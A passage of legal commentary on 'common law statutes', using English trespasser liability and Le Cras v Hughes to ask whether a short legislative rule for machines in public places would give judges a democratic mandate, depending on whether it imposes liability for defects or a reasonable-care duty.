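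Dickinson accepts what he calls "common law statutes", which state a general standard and leave judges to apply it. English law on trespassers shows how this can work. When the House of Lords abandoned its 1929 rule in 1972, the judges did not quite agree on a replacement. Parliament supplied a general standard in 1984, and judges have been working out the details since. It requires an occupier who knows of a danger, and has reason to expect people near it, to take reasonable care in all the circumstances if the risk calls for some protection.

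A legislature could write an equally short rule for machines in public places. Judges would then be in much the same position as Mansfield's court was in *Le Cras v Hughes*, when it interpreted the ban on insurance without a stake in the insured property. They would have a democratic mandate for the general policy and room to adjust the details as the machines improved.

How much this helps with legitimacy depends on what the short rule requires. If it requires businesses to pay for injuries from defective machines, elected representatives have chosen who bears the risk, and judges only have to decide what "defective" means. If it requires businesses to take reasonable care, the legislature has mostly repeated the common law, and judges still have to decide how much injury the public should accept in exchange for cheaper deliveries.
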